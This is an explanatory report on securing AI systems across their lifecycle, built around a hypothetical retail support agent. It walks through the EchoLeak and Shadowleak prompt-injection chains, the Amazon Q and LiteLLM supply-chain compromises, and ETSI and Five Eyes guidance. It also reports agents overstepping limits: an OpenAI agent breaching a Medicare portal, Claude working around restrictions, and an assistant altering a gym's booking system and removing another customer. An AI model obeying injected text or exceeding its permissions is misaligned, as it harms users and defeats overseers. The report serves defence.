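# Securing AI Systems Across Their Whole Lifecycle

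## What does it mean to secure the whole life of an AI system?

Lifecycle security means protecting an AI system at every stage, from the first design decisions to shutdown. It covers every stage because attackers can do damage at many points, and a weakness from one stage often surfaces in another. If an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data, the effect may appear in a product months later, and a firewall around the finished product will not prevent it.

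How many stages there are depends on who is counting. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from the United States and other countries in November 2023, have four: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, adds the end of life. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, arrive at 32, because they draw a new boundary wherever the likely attackers, the exposed material or the way of reaching it changes. On that rule, training a model on example answers and then adjusting it to people's preferences are separate stages, since a dishonest curator can corrupt the examples and a dishonest rater can corrupt the preferences.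 So fine a division is useful to a specialist hunting for gaps. It comes from a synthesis of earlier literature, though, and not from measurements of attacks, and for most purposes five stages are enough:

- **Design:** a team decides what the system is for, what it may do and who might attack it.
- **Development:** the team gathers data, trains or chooses a model, and builds and tests the application.
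- **Deployment:** the system goes into use, with its access rights and settings in place.
- **Operation and maintenance:** staff watch the system, update it and respond to incidents.
- **Retirement:** the owner shuts the system down and disposes of its data, model files and keys.

Security in this sense concerns deliberate attacks. A system has a security problem if it pays out a wrong refund because a stranger planted an instruction in an email, but a reliability problem if it does so because it misread a date.

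### An example system and its parts

A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to handle customer emails about problems such as late parcels and broken kettles. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which lets it act on other systems. This one reads the emails, searches the customer database and issues refunds. A software company (the integrator) built the agent on a model that it pays another company (the provider) to use. The integrator also connected a parcel-tracking tool from a separate company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The retailer is the deployer because it puts the finished agent to use.

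The model is only one of the things here worth attacking. The NCSC's list of assets to protect also includes data, user feedback, prompts and logs, and Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, add credentials such as passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys. In the support agent the main targets look like this:

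| Part | In the support agent | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider's text collection, plus old support emails that the integrator uses for extra training | Plant examples that change how the model behaves |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output | Steal a copy of the model, or alter it for everyone who uses it |
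| Prompts | The integrator's standing instructions on tone and refund policy | Learn the rules in order to get round them, or rewrite them |
| Retrieved documents | Emails, order records and help pages that the agent pulls in as it works | Hide text in them that acts as an instruction |
| Tools | Database search, refunds, the outside parcel tracker | Move money, extract customer data, or feed back false results |
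| Credentials | The keys that open the database and the payment service | Use those services directly, without going near the model |
| Logs | Records of emails, searches and replies | Read customers' private details, or erase the traces of an attack |

An attacker has to break in to reach some parts of an AI system, but others are open by design, such as a support address that must accept messages from strangers. Microsoft (2026) says unsafe input can enter through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, stored memory and outside interfaces. It also recommends giving training data and weights the same protection as source code.

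### How an agent works, and why text can redirect it

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text and adds it to the text. An ordinary program around the model looks up orders and makes payments, which the model cannot do by itself. A single run of the support agent goes roughly as follows.

1. An email arrives. The program assembles a prompt from the integrator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the email itself.
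2. The model continues the text. Its output may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a request in a fixed format, for example to look up order 5127.
3. The program recognises the request and carries it out, using the agent's credentials.
4. The program adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. The loop goes on until the model produces a final reply or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

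The trouble starts in steps 1 and 4, where the refund policy, the customer's complaint and the database record all end up in one sequence of tokens. Suppose the customer's email contains a line, in white text on a white background, stating that a manager has approved a £900 refund to a new card and that the agent should issue it now. The integrator meant the email as material for the model to work on, but the model may well treat the line as an instruction and then produce a request to the refund tool.

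In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. When the text is in an email, security specialists call the injection indirect, because the attacker only leaves the text for the system to pick up and never touches the system itself.

Web developers in the 1990s faced a problem that looks like prompt injection. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless websites pasted visitors' text directly into those commands, which let visitors insert commands of their own. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text separately (a "parameterised query"), so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the NCSC, argues that no such fix is available for language models.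 A model takes instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from it.

Developers can still fence off the email with tags, train the model to give the system prompt priority over anything it finds in a document, or run a detector over incoming mail. These measures make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did. That judgement is about the models of late 2025, and the post presents it as highly likely rather than proven.

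The post instead proposes treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, a trusted helper whom a stranger can talk into using its authority for the stranger's benefit. This gives a clear way to measure risk, which is to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools. For the support agent, this means that anyone with an email account can search the customer database and issue refunds unless something other than the model stops them.

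Data poisoning goes to work much earlier. Here the attacker plants harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Microsoft's illustration is an imaginary login system that someone has poisoned to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle; the picture then works as a skeleton key. An injected email normally affects the run that takes it in. A poisoned model carries the fault in its weights into every run, possibly for every company that uses the model, until someone retrains or replaces it. (The difference narrows when an agent keeps a memory between runs, since injected text can lodge there and come back weeks later.)

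### What came from ordinary software security

The practice of securing a product stage by stage is more than twenty years old. In early 2002, Microsoft began holding "security pushes", which were periods of intensive code review and testing on nearly finished products. It then spread this work across all of development and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the security work done in each phase of software development. A security adviser joins the product team while it is still settling requirements. During design, the team does threat modelling. It lists what the software must protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach it, the harm that could follow and how likely that harm is, and then picks countermeasures. Programmers run tools that scan their code for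 known kinds of mistake, and "fuzzing" tools that feed the program malformed input. Before release, a team from outside the product group does a final review. After release, the company responds to reports of new flaws and investigates how each one was missed.

Microsoft's security staff ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the process. They considered penetration testing, in which testers attack the finished product, much less useful for making software secure. Lipner and Howard reasoned that if penetration testing finds many holes, the earlier phases have failed, and the team should revisit those phases as well as patch the holes. Much of the case for lifecycle security in AI rests on the same argument.

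Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system to go through large parts of the process, had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities than its predecessor, and its web server needed one security bulletin in two years. Lipner and Howard found this encouraging but said it was too early for firm claims. They were right to be careful, because a company that compares its own releases before and after adopting a process cannot separate the effect of the process from the other differences between them.

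The original SDL suited software that shipped every year or two. Cloud services change daily or even several times a day, so Microsoft moved to continuous checks (Microsoft, 2024). The wider industry calls security at this pace DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations. *DevSecOps Practices*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as building security into every phase of the software lifecycle. In the reference model that NIST uses, software moves from planning through development, building, testing, release and deployment into operation, and has to pass a control gate before each move. For instance, if a scanner finds a password in the code, the gate can stay shut until someone removes it. Problems that appear late go back to planning as new requirements.

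Machine-learning engineers have a parallel discipline, MLOps, which automates data preparation, model training and release, and performance monitoring to keep models running reliably and cheaply. Batzolis and colleagues argue that lifecycle frameworks like this leave several security tasks implicit, including checking where data came from, signing model files, controlling what agents may do and retiring old systems.

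Much of the older practice transfers to AI with little change. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a NIST publication that extends the institute's general rules for secure software. It starts from the observation that AI systems inherit much of the risk of any other digital system. For example, the key to the retailer's payment service can leak through a careless backup whether or not a language model is involved.

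Other practices inherited from software security fit AI systems badly, mainly because a model's behaviour comes from data. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary code can change the line that causes it, but a model has no such line. Booth and colleagues note that developers can track and reproduce the code that defines a model's structure, but the final weights exist only after training, and records of everything that went into them are incomplete. They advise developers to apply secure practices where possible and document which parts those practices do not cover. They also note that the boundary between code and data is blurred in AI systems, which are controlled through plain human language. Someone writing a threat model for a conventional web shop can treat a customer's complaint as inert text, but for the support agent they have to treat the same complaint as a possible command.

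Batzolis and colleagues describe a feedback loop from the running application to the training data, through which hostile user input can enter the next version of a model. Suppose the integrator uses replies that customers rated highly for further training. A ring of fraudsters could give top marks to every over-generous refund, and the next version of the agent would learn from those ratings. No email in the scheme needs to contain an instruction, so a prompt-injection detector would have nothing to find. A check before the first release would come too early to catch the scheme. The NCSC asks developers to check and clean user feedback before it goes into a model, on the ground that training data defines what the system does.

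In February 2026, Microsoft extended its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to AI, with new work on threat modelling, monitoring, agent memory, agent identity, model publishing and ways to shut a system down. Microsoft named these topics in the announcement and promised practical guidance in later months.

### Three uses of the word "lifecycle"

People in the field use "lifecycle" to mean different things, so two products for securing "the AI lifecycle" can have almost nothing in common. In this report, the word means the life of a model or system, from data to retirement. The two other uses of the word fit within this definition.

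Many security companies use "lifecycle" to mean the software development lifecycle, in which AI coding agents now do part of the work. NIST (2025) lists agents and chatbots among the components of the planning phase, and Microsoft points out that NIST's DevSecOps guidance notes where AI enters the activities of each phase. Opinions differ somewhat on how much this changes. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* contends that NIST's framework assumes predictable tools, human quantities of code and programmers who can learn secure habits, and that none of these assumptions holds for AI. Sonar sells code analysis and has an interest in that conclusion. Booth and colleagues (2024) say more simply that developers should evaluate all source code before use, whether a person or a machine wrote it. That rule is sound, but it does not settle who will check so much code.

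For the support agent, this is mainly a development issue. If the integrator's programmers had a coding agent write the refund function, a flaw in that function is a flaw in the product, and the usual reviews should catch it. The coding agent is also an AI system with its own weights, tools and credentials, so somebody has to secure its lifecycle too.

AgentWard, a proposed set of defences for agents, uses "lifecycle" to mean the steps of a single agent run, from receiving an input to taking the final action. The five numbered steps above are a lifecycle in this sense. The support agent may go through them thousands of times a week, all within the operation stage. A control on the run, such as a £50 refund cap that the surrounding program enforces, limits how much money the retailer can lose to an injected email. But someone has to choose the cap during design and, months into operation,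 notice if a suspicious number of refunds are coming in at £49.

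## What did the well-known agent vulnerabilities show?

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how attackers can compromise real AI products. In EchoLeak, researchers used a single email to make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data. In the other three, intruders inserted malicious code into official software releases, once in Amazon's coding assistant and twice in LiteLLM, a component of many AI applications. EchoLeak and the Amazon attack both depended on a model following text written by an outsider. In EchoLeak, that text also provided the initial access, while the intruders in the other three incidents used credentials that gave more access than the job required or that should already have been cancelled.

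### EchoLeak (June 2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails and files the employee has permission to read, adds relevant passages to the prompt and has a language model write the answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, can put a stranger's email in the same prompt as the company's internal plans.

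In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data with such an email. The employee did not have to click on anything, which is why security specialists call the attack "zero-click". Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed it from public accounts:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a routine business request to a person. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injections, but this wording got past it.
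2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in it.
3. The model writes an answer that includes an image, and the image's web address contains the confidential data. Microsoft had a filter to strip outside links from answers. It caught the usual way of writing a link but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
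4. The chat window tries to load the image automatically. To load an image, a browser has to send its address to a server, so the data leaves with the request.
5. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the attacker sent the request through that service.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen nothing worse than what looked like a broken image.

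Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer, but the researchers extracted data beyond the email itself from Copilot in a controlled demonstration. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). According to both entries, the attacker needed no account and no action from the victim.

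Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers did not have to install anything.

Microsoft had seen this pattern before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, half a year before Aim Security found an attack that needed no click. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts about a dozen products with similar flaws. He blames a combination of three conditions: the system can read private data, takes in text from attackers, and can send data out.

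ChatGPT's Deep Research agent met all three conditions when a user connected it to Gmail. In June 2025, researchers reported an attack called Shadowleak, which used hidden text in an email to instruct the agent to look for sensitive messages, put them in a web address and visit that address. The request came from the servers that run the agent, so a company watching only its own computers and network could have missed it. The flaw was fixed in early August, and Shadowleak has no known victims either.

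Microsoft could have stopped EchoLeak at several stages. At the design stage, it could have excluded outside emails from answers that draw on internal files, or decided not to display outside links and images. During development, testers who knew about the 2024 flaw could have tried every way of writing a link. At deployment, a stricter list of approved domains would have blocked the automatic request. Monitoring during operation was less likely to stop the attack, because the browser's request went to a Microsoft address.

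### The tampered Amazon Q extension (July 2025)

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Programmers can install it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Anyone can read the extension's source code on GitHub, a website where developers store and jointly edit code, but only people with the right permissions should be able to change it.

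In July 2025, an outsider changed the code of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used a GitHub token (a kind of password for programs) from the settings of AWS's automated build system. The token had broader permissions than it should have, and it let the intruder add code to the public repository. The build system then automatically included that code in the next release. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. AWS found out on 23 July, after security researchers raised the alarm.

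The new code contained plain-English instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. This resembles prompt injection, but AWS delivered the text to customers inside its own product rather than through an email or web page, so a filter that checks incoming documents would not have examined it.

AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, reports AWS's statement that no customers lost data. According to SC Media, citing the news site 404 Media, the intruder claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's poor security. In either case, AWS's defences were not what prevented damage.

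AWS cancelled the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0, but was slower to say plainly what had happened. In a notice on the evening of 23 July, it described an attempt at a "potentially unapproved code modification". By 25 July, AWS had acknowledged in its bulletin that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and told customers to stop using every copy of version 1.84.0.

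Nearly all the missed opportunities to stop the attack were in development. The intruder could not have made the edit with a token that could read the code but not change it. A reviewer comparing version 1.84.0 with the previous one would have had a good chance of noticing an instruction to delete everything. The malicious code could not run, so probably nobody at AWS had tried to run it before the release.

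AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw, disclosed in June 2026, in the software underneath the Amazon Q extensions. If a programmer opened a project folder that an attacker had prepared, and agreed to trust it when prompted, commands in the folder's configuration files could run automatically. A narrower build token would not have helped, because the mistake was in the design of the rules about which files to trust.

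### LiteLLM and the security scanner (March 2026)

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application call models from many providers in the same way. Some organisations also run it as an AI gateway, a server that logs, checks and blocks their AI traffic. If the integrator of the retailer's support agent used LiteLLM, it would sit between the agent and the provider's model and hold the keys to the provider's service. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts its downloads at about 3.4 million a day. Some people have it without choosing it, because other AI tools, including agent frameworks and MCP servers, install it as a component.

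The attack on LiteLLM began in a different product. Trivy is a free scanner from the company Aqua Security, and developers run it to find known vulnerabilities in their software. The events unfolded over about a month, as Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and LiteLLM's own reports describe:

- **Late February:** Intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and stole a powerful access token.
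- **1 March:** The Trivy team disclosed the breach and replaced its credentials. It missed some, and the intruders kept their access.
- **19 March:** The intruders published a malicious version of Trivy. They also took over Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where they redirected 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. The code stole credentials first and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.
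- **24 March:** Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which Python programmers install software. They used credentials that the poisoned scanner had collected from LiteLLM's build system.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses in LiteLLM's own build. All the build steps ran in one shared environment. The credentials for publishing new versions were stored there permanently, where any step could read them. The build also did not "pin" Trivy, a security scanner, to one exact version that someone had already checked. Trivy did not need the publishing credentials, but LiteLLM had in effect trusted it with them because it was a security tool.

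The malicious versions searched the victim's computer for passwords, cloud credentials and cryptographic keys and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, but Snyk reports about three hours, from 10:39 to roughly 13:38. LiteLLM also warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00. At Snyk's daily download rate, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Both figures are rough upper limits, because anyone whose settings specified an older version would have received that version instead.

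The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though the headline omits the "may". Even if credentials were exposed, that does not prove that a thief used them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) connects the Trivy breach to malicious releases of another package, telnyx, so the thieves used the breach against more than LiteLLM.

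LiteLLM replaced its keys, stopped releasing new versions and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. Its new build system separates testing, scanning and publishing, and had produced a clean release by 30 March. The company also began signing its releases so users could check where they came from. This was sensible because the attackers seem to have bypassed the official build in March and uploaded their packages directly.

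Aqua Security could have stopped the attack during operation by replacing every credential after the February breach, and LiteLLM could have stopped it during development by pinning Trivy or keeping the publishing credentials out of Trivy's reach. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were safe because the company had pinned the components inside it.

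### The key that nobody cancelled (October 2026)

Seven months later, LiteLLM's official release pipeline published malware as version 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) says the pipeline "built, signed and published" this version, so a user who checked the signature would have found that the release came from LiteLLM.

The trouble at LiteLLM started with the company's own agents, which wrote changes to its code on an experimental platform and submitted them on GitHub. The agents needed a GitHub token with very limited access to do this, but the one in the platform's settings belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that this token gave control over every repository and was exempt from the extra login checks GitHub requires for sensitive actions.

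On 27 May, a configuration file containing the platform's master key went into a public repository by mistake. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and put the key on a list of keys to cancel, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and copy the owner's token.

The intruder used that token to collect more credentials from LiteLLM's build system, including those of two engineers, and then tried to point the release system at a malicious copy of the code. Strict approval rules blocked the first attempt, so the intruder switched them off with the owner's token. LiteLLM normally also required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to get fixes out faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the intruder had stolen enough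 accounts to do both.

Jensen and Wang point out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove it. They think the intruder used the engineers' accounts mainly to attract less attention.

The malicious release appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed it shortly before 13:00, froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. The security company Wiz estimates that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense, which Wiz calls "LLMjacking".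 By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

LiteLLM responded by removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and began cancelling all its tokens. In November it changed its signing method so it no longer had to store a signing key. Police have charged two men over their alleged membership of the group linked to the March attack, but the October intruder remains unidentified.

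The best opportunity came during operation, when staff already knew about the exposed key and only had to cancel it. LiteLLM could also have given the agents their own account with limited permissions when it set up the platform. A stranger could still have used the exposed key to get in, but would not have found the owner's token there.

### Agents that overstepped without an attacker

Some of the most widely reported events of 2026 involved no outside attacker. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic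 described similar behaviour by its model Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

A detector for malicious instructions doesn't help when an agent goes too far in pursuing its own task, because there are no such instructions to detect. Limits on what the agent can access help in the same way here as when it follows instructions in a stranger's email.

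### Would one check have been enough?

The table lists what could have interrupted each attack at each stage. Bold type marks a measure that would probably have stopped the attack by itself.

| Case | Design | Development | Deployment | Operation and maintenance | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | **Show no outside links or images in answers** | Test unusual ways of writing links | Remove the Teams service from the approved list | Watch for unusual requests (weak, because the request went to Microsoft) | None |
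| Amazon Q | Require confirmation before the assistant deletes anything | **Narrow the build token**; review changes before release | Limit what the assistant can delete | Look for unexplained code changes | None |
| LiteLLM, March | **Keep publishing credentials away from the scanner** | **Pin the scanner to a version already checked** | Customers pin LiteLLM | **Aqua Security replaces every credential after the first breach** | None |
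| LiteLLM, October | **Give the agents a narrow GitHub account** | Check files for keys before making them public | Keep the device-bound approval (weak, because the owner's token could remove it) | **Cancel the exposed key in May** | Shut the platform down, if it was no longer in use, and cancel its token |

Reddy and Gujral's analysis of EchoLeak does not quite support their conclusion that no single check would have been enough, a claim often made by people who argue for security at every stage. They list eight defences and mark four as sufficient against the automatic leak, including a stricter browser rule. They also rate one defence inconsistently. Their text presents keeping outside emails away from questions on internal projects as a complete answer to EchoLeak, but their table marks it as failing to stop the leak. They did no experiments, so all these ratings are judgements.

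EchoLeak is the hardest of the four cases to settle. Microsoft could have stopped the image from loading by removing the Teams service from the approved list, but an attacker could still have put the data in a link and hoped someone clicked it. A ban on displaying outside links and images would have blocked both methods. Amazon stopped displaying links in another of its assistants, Q for Business, after researchers found a similar leak. Such a ban is less convenient for users, and it doesn't fix the underlying weakness, since Copilot could still follow a stranger's instructions and, for example, give an employee a false answer.

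The other three cases are simpler. A narrower token would have kept the intruder out of Amazon Q's code. In March, LiteLLM would have been safe if it had used an older, checked copy of Trivy. In October, it needed to cancel one key that was already on its list. None of these measures is specific to AI, and a competent security team would have recommended them to any software company. The claim that no single check would have been enough is therefore wrong about these attacks.

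A better argument for covering the whole lifecycle is that nobody knew beforehand which check would matter. LiteLLM is the clearest example. After March, it rebuilt the part of its process that had failed, adding separate environments and signed releases. The October intruder got in through an old key and an agent's token, and the new release process then signed the malware as legitimate.

Adding more checks does not always make a system safer, though. In Aim Security's demonstration, the EchoLeak attack got past three Microsoft defences one after another. In LiteLLM, the owner's token could switch off all the approval rules, even though they looked like separate barriers. Before adding another check, a security team should find out whether a stolen credential that defeats the existing checks would defeat the new one too.

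## What do standards and governments ask for, and who is responsible?

Official guidance recommends most of the measures that would have stopped the attacks on Amazon Q and LiteLLM, such as narrow permissions and careful handling of outside components, but companies are mostly free to ignore it. European Union law includes a security duty for AI systems, but the duty covers only systems in sensitive fields and does not apply until December 2027. For an ordinary product like the retailer's support agent, the provider, the integrator and the retailer largely decide among themselves who secures what.

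### The European standard

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, grew out of British work. In January 2025, a little over a year after the NCSC and its partners issued their guidelines, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI followed with a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European standard in December. The standard cites the NCSC guidelines under seven of its thirteen principles, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

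The standard is also voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company that claims to meet the standard must satisfy every requirement but can depart from the recommendations.

Most provisions apply to one or more of three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it into use or maintain it, and data custodians keep data accurate and control who may use it. One company can belong to several groups. In the running example, the provider is a developer, and so is the integrator, because it gave the model extra training and built a system on it. The retailer is a system operator and a data custodian for its customers' records. If the integrator runs the agent for the retailer under contract, it is also a system operator.

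The table gives some of the provisions in each phase.

| Phase | What ETSI asks for | Force | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (4 principles) | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | Shall | Developers and system operators |
| | Tell system operators about threats that developers cannot resolve | Shall | Developers |
| | Build in ways for people to oversee the system | Should | Developers, system operators or both |
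| Development (5 principles) | Keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them | Shall | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| | Release cryptographic hashes of any model components that others receive | Shall | Developers |
| | Use independent security testers | Should | Developers and system operators |
| Deployment (1 principle) | Tell users where and how the system will use and store their data | Shall | System operators |
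| | Explain the system's limits and how it might fail | Shall | System operators |
| | Help users contain the damage from a security incident | Should | Developers and system operators |
| Maintenance (2 principles) | Log what the system and its users do | Shall | System operators |
| | Analyse the logs for breaches and odd behaviour | Should | System operators |
| | Test a major update as if it were a new model | Should | Developers |
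| End of life (1 principle) | Securely delete data and configuration details when shutting a system down | Shall | Developers and system operators, with data custodians |
| | Involve data custodians when passing a model or its training data to another company | Shall | Developers and system operators |

(A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and see whether the two match.)

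LiteLLM, whose agents held the owner's GitHub token, would have failed the rule on permissions in October 2026.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats matters most for prompt injection, which developers can make harder but cannot eliminate. The provider has to warn the integrator, the integrator the retailer, and the retailer the people who use the agent. ETSI recommends that the warning cover the possible impact and what to do about it. A retailer that had received such a warning would find it hard to argue that the £900 refund was unforeseeable.

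ETSI is less strict about the period after launch. Five of the eight maintenance provisions are recommendations. Oddly, ETSI requires logging but doesn't require anyone to read the logs, so the retailer could record all those suspicious £49 refunds, never look at the records, and still meet the requirement. The end-of-life phase has only two provisions, which cover data, models and configuration details but don't mention access keys. Batzolis and colleagues list keys that stay valid after a system is retired among the dangers of that stage.

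The standard also leaves a lot to judgement. System operators may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls. One retailer could therefore cap refunds at £50 and another at £5,000, and both could claim to meet the standard. ETSI has published a companion guide with examples and a separate document on how to assess whether a system conforms. Both should narrow the range somewhat.

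### What the Five Eyes agencies say about agents

ETSI's provisions apply to AI systems in general and do not single out agents. The most detailed government advice on agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes published together on 1 May. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls the advice the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents and notes that it is not legally binding.

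The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its task needs. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.
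- **Design and configuration:** the builders put the system together insecurely. A company has an agent that sorts customer-support tickets, and it adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing what the component can reach. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission checks from when it started up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.
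- **Behaviour:** the agent does something that its owners did not intend, with or without an attacker. An insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.
- **Structure:** trouble spreads through the connections between agents and tools. One agent invents an answer, the next treats it as fact, and a malicious tool feeds instructions back into the system.
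- **Accountability:** several agents each contribute part of a decision, such as approving a payment, and their logs are too fragmented for anyone to work out which one caused the mistake.

The categories overlap a good deal, since excessive access plays a part in at least the first three scenarios, but they are still useful as a checklist. The support-ticket scenario is similar to that of the retailer's agent, with the parcel tracker in place of the scheduling component. The integrator could ask whether the surrounding program checks the agent's permission before each refund or only once at startup.

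Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. The agencies address the design recommendations mainly to developers, the development ones to developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation ones to vendors and the organisations that run agents. They do not treat retirement as a separate phase. They also do not rank the recommendations, so a small retailer that can afford to follow only ten gets little help choosing them.

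Their most far-reaching advice is about which tasks to give an agent, and it differs between the introduction and the conclusion. In the introduction, they say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they say organisations should begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and deploy agents step by step, which would allow riskier tasks later. Under the introduction's stricter wording, the retailer should not use its support agent at all, because the agent reads personal data and pays out money.

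The gradual reading fits the rest of the document better. Many of the agencies' recommendations concern human approval for high-impact actions, and these would be largely pointless if agents never took any. On this reading, the retailer could start with an agent that only drafts replies for staff to send. It could then allow small refunds, and widen or withdraw the agent's powers depending on test results. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a web form might be enough to handle most reports of broken kettles.

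A task that seems low-risk can still be risky because of what the AI agent is able to change. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user asked to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. In August, the Australian Cyber Security Centre cited the incident as an example of an agent finding a loophole that achieves the goal but defeats the intention.

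### NIST's unfinished work

NIST has two main projects on securing AI systems, and neither gives the builders of the support agent much to work with yet.

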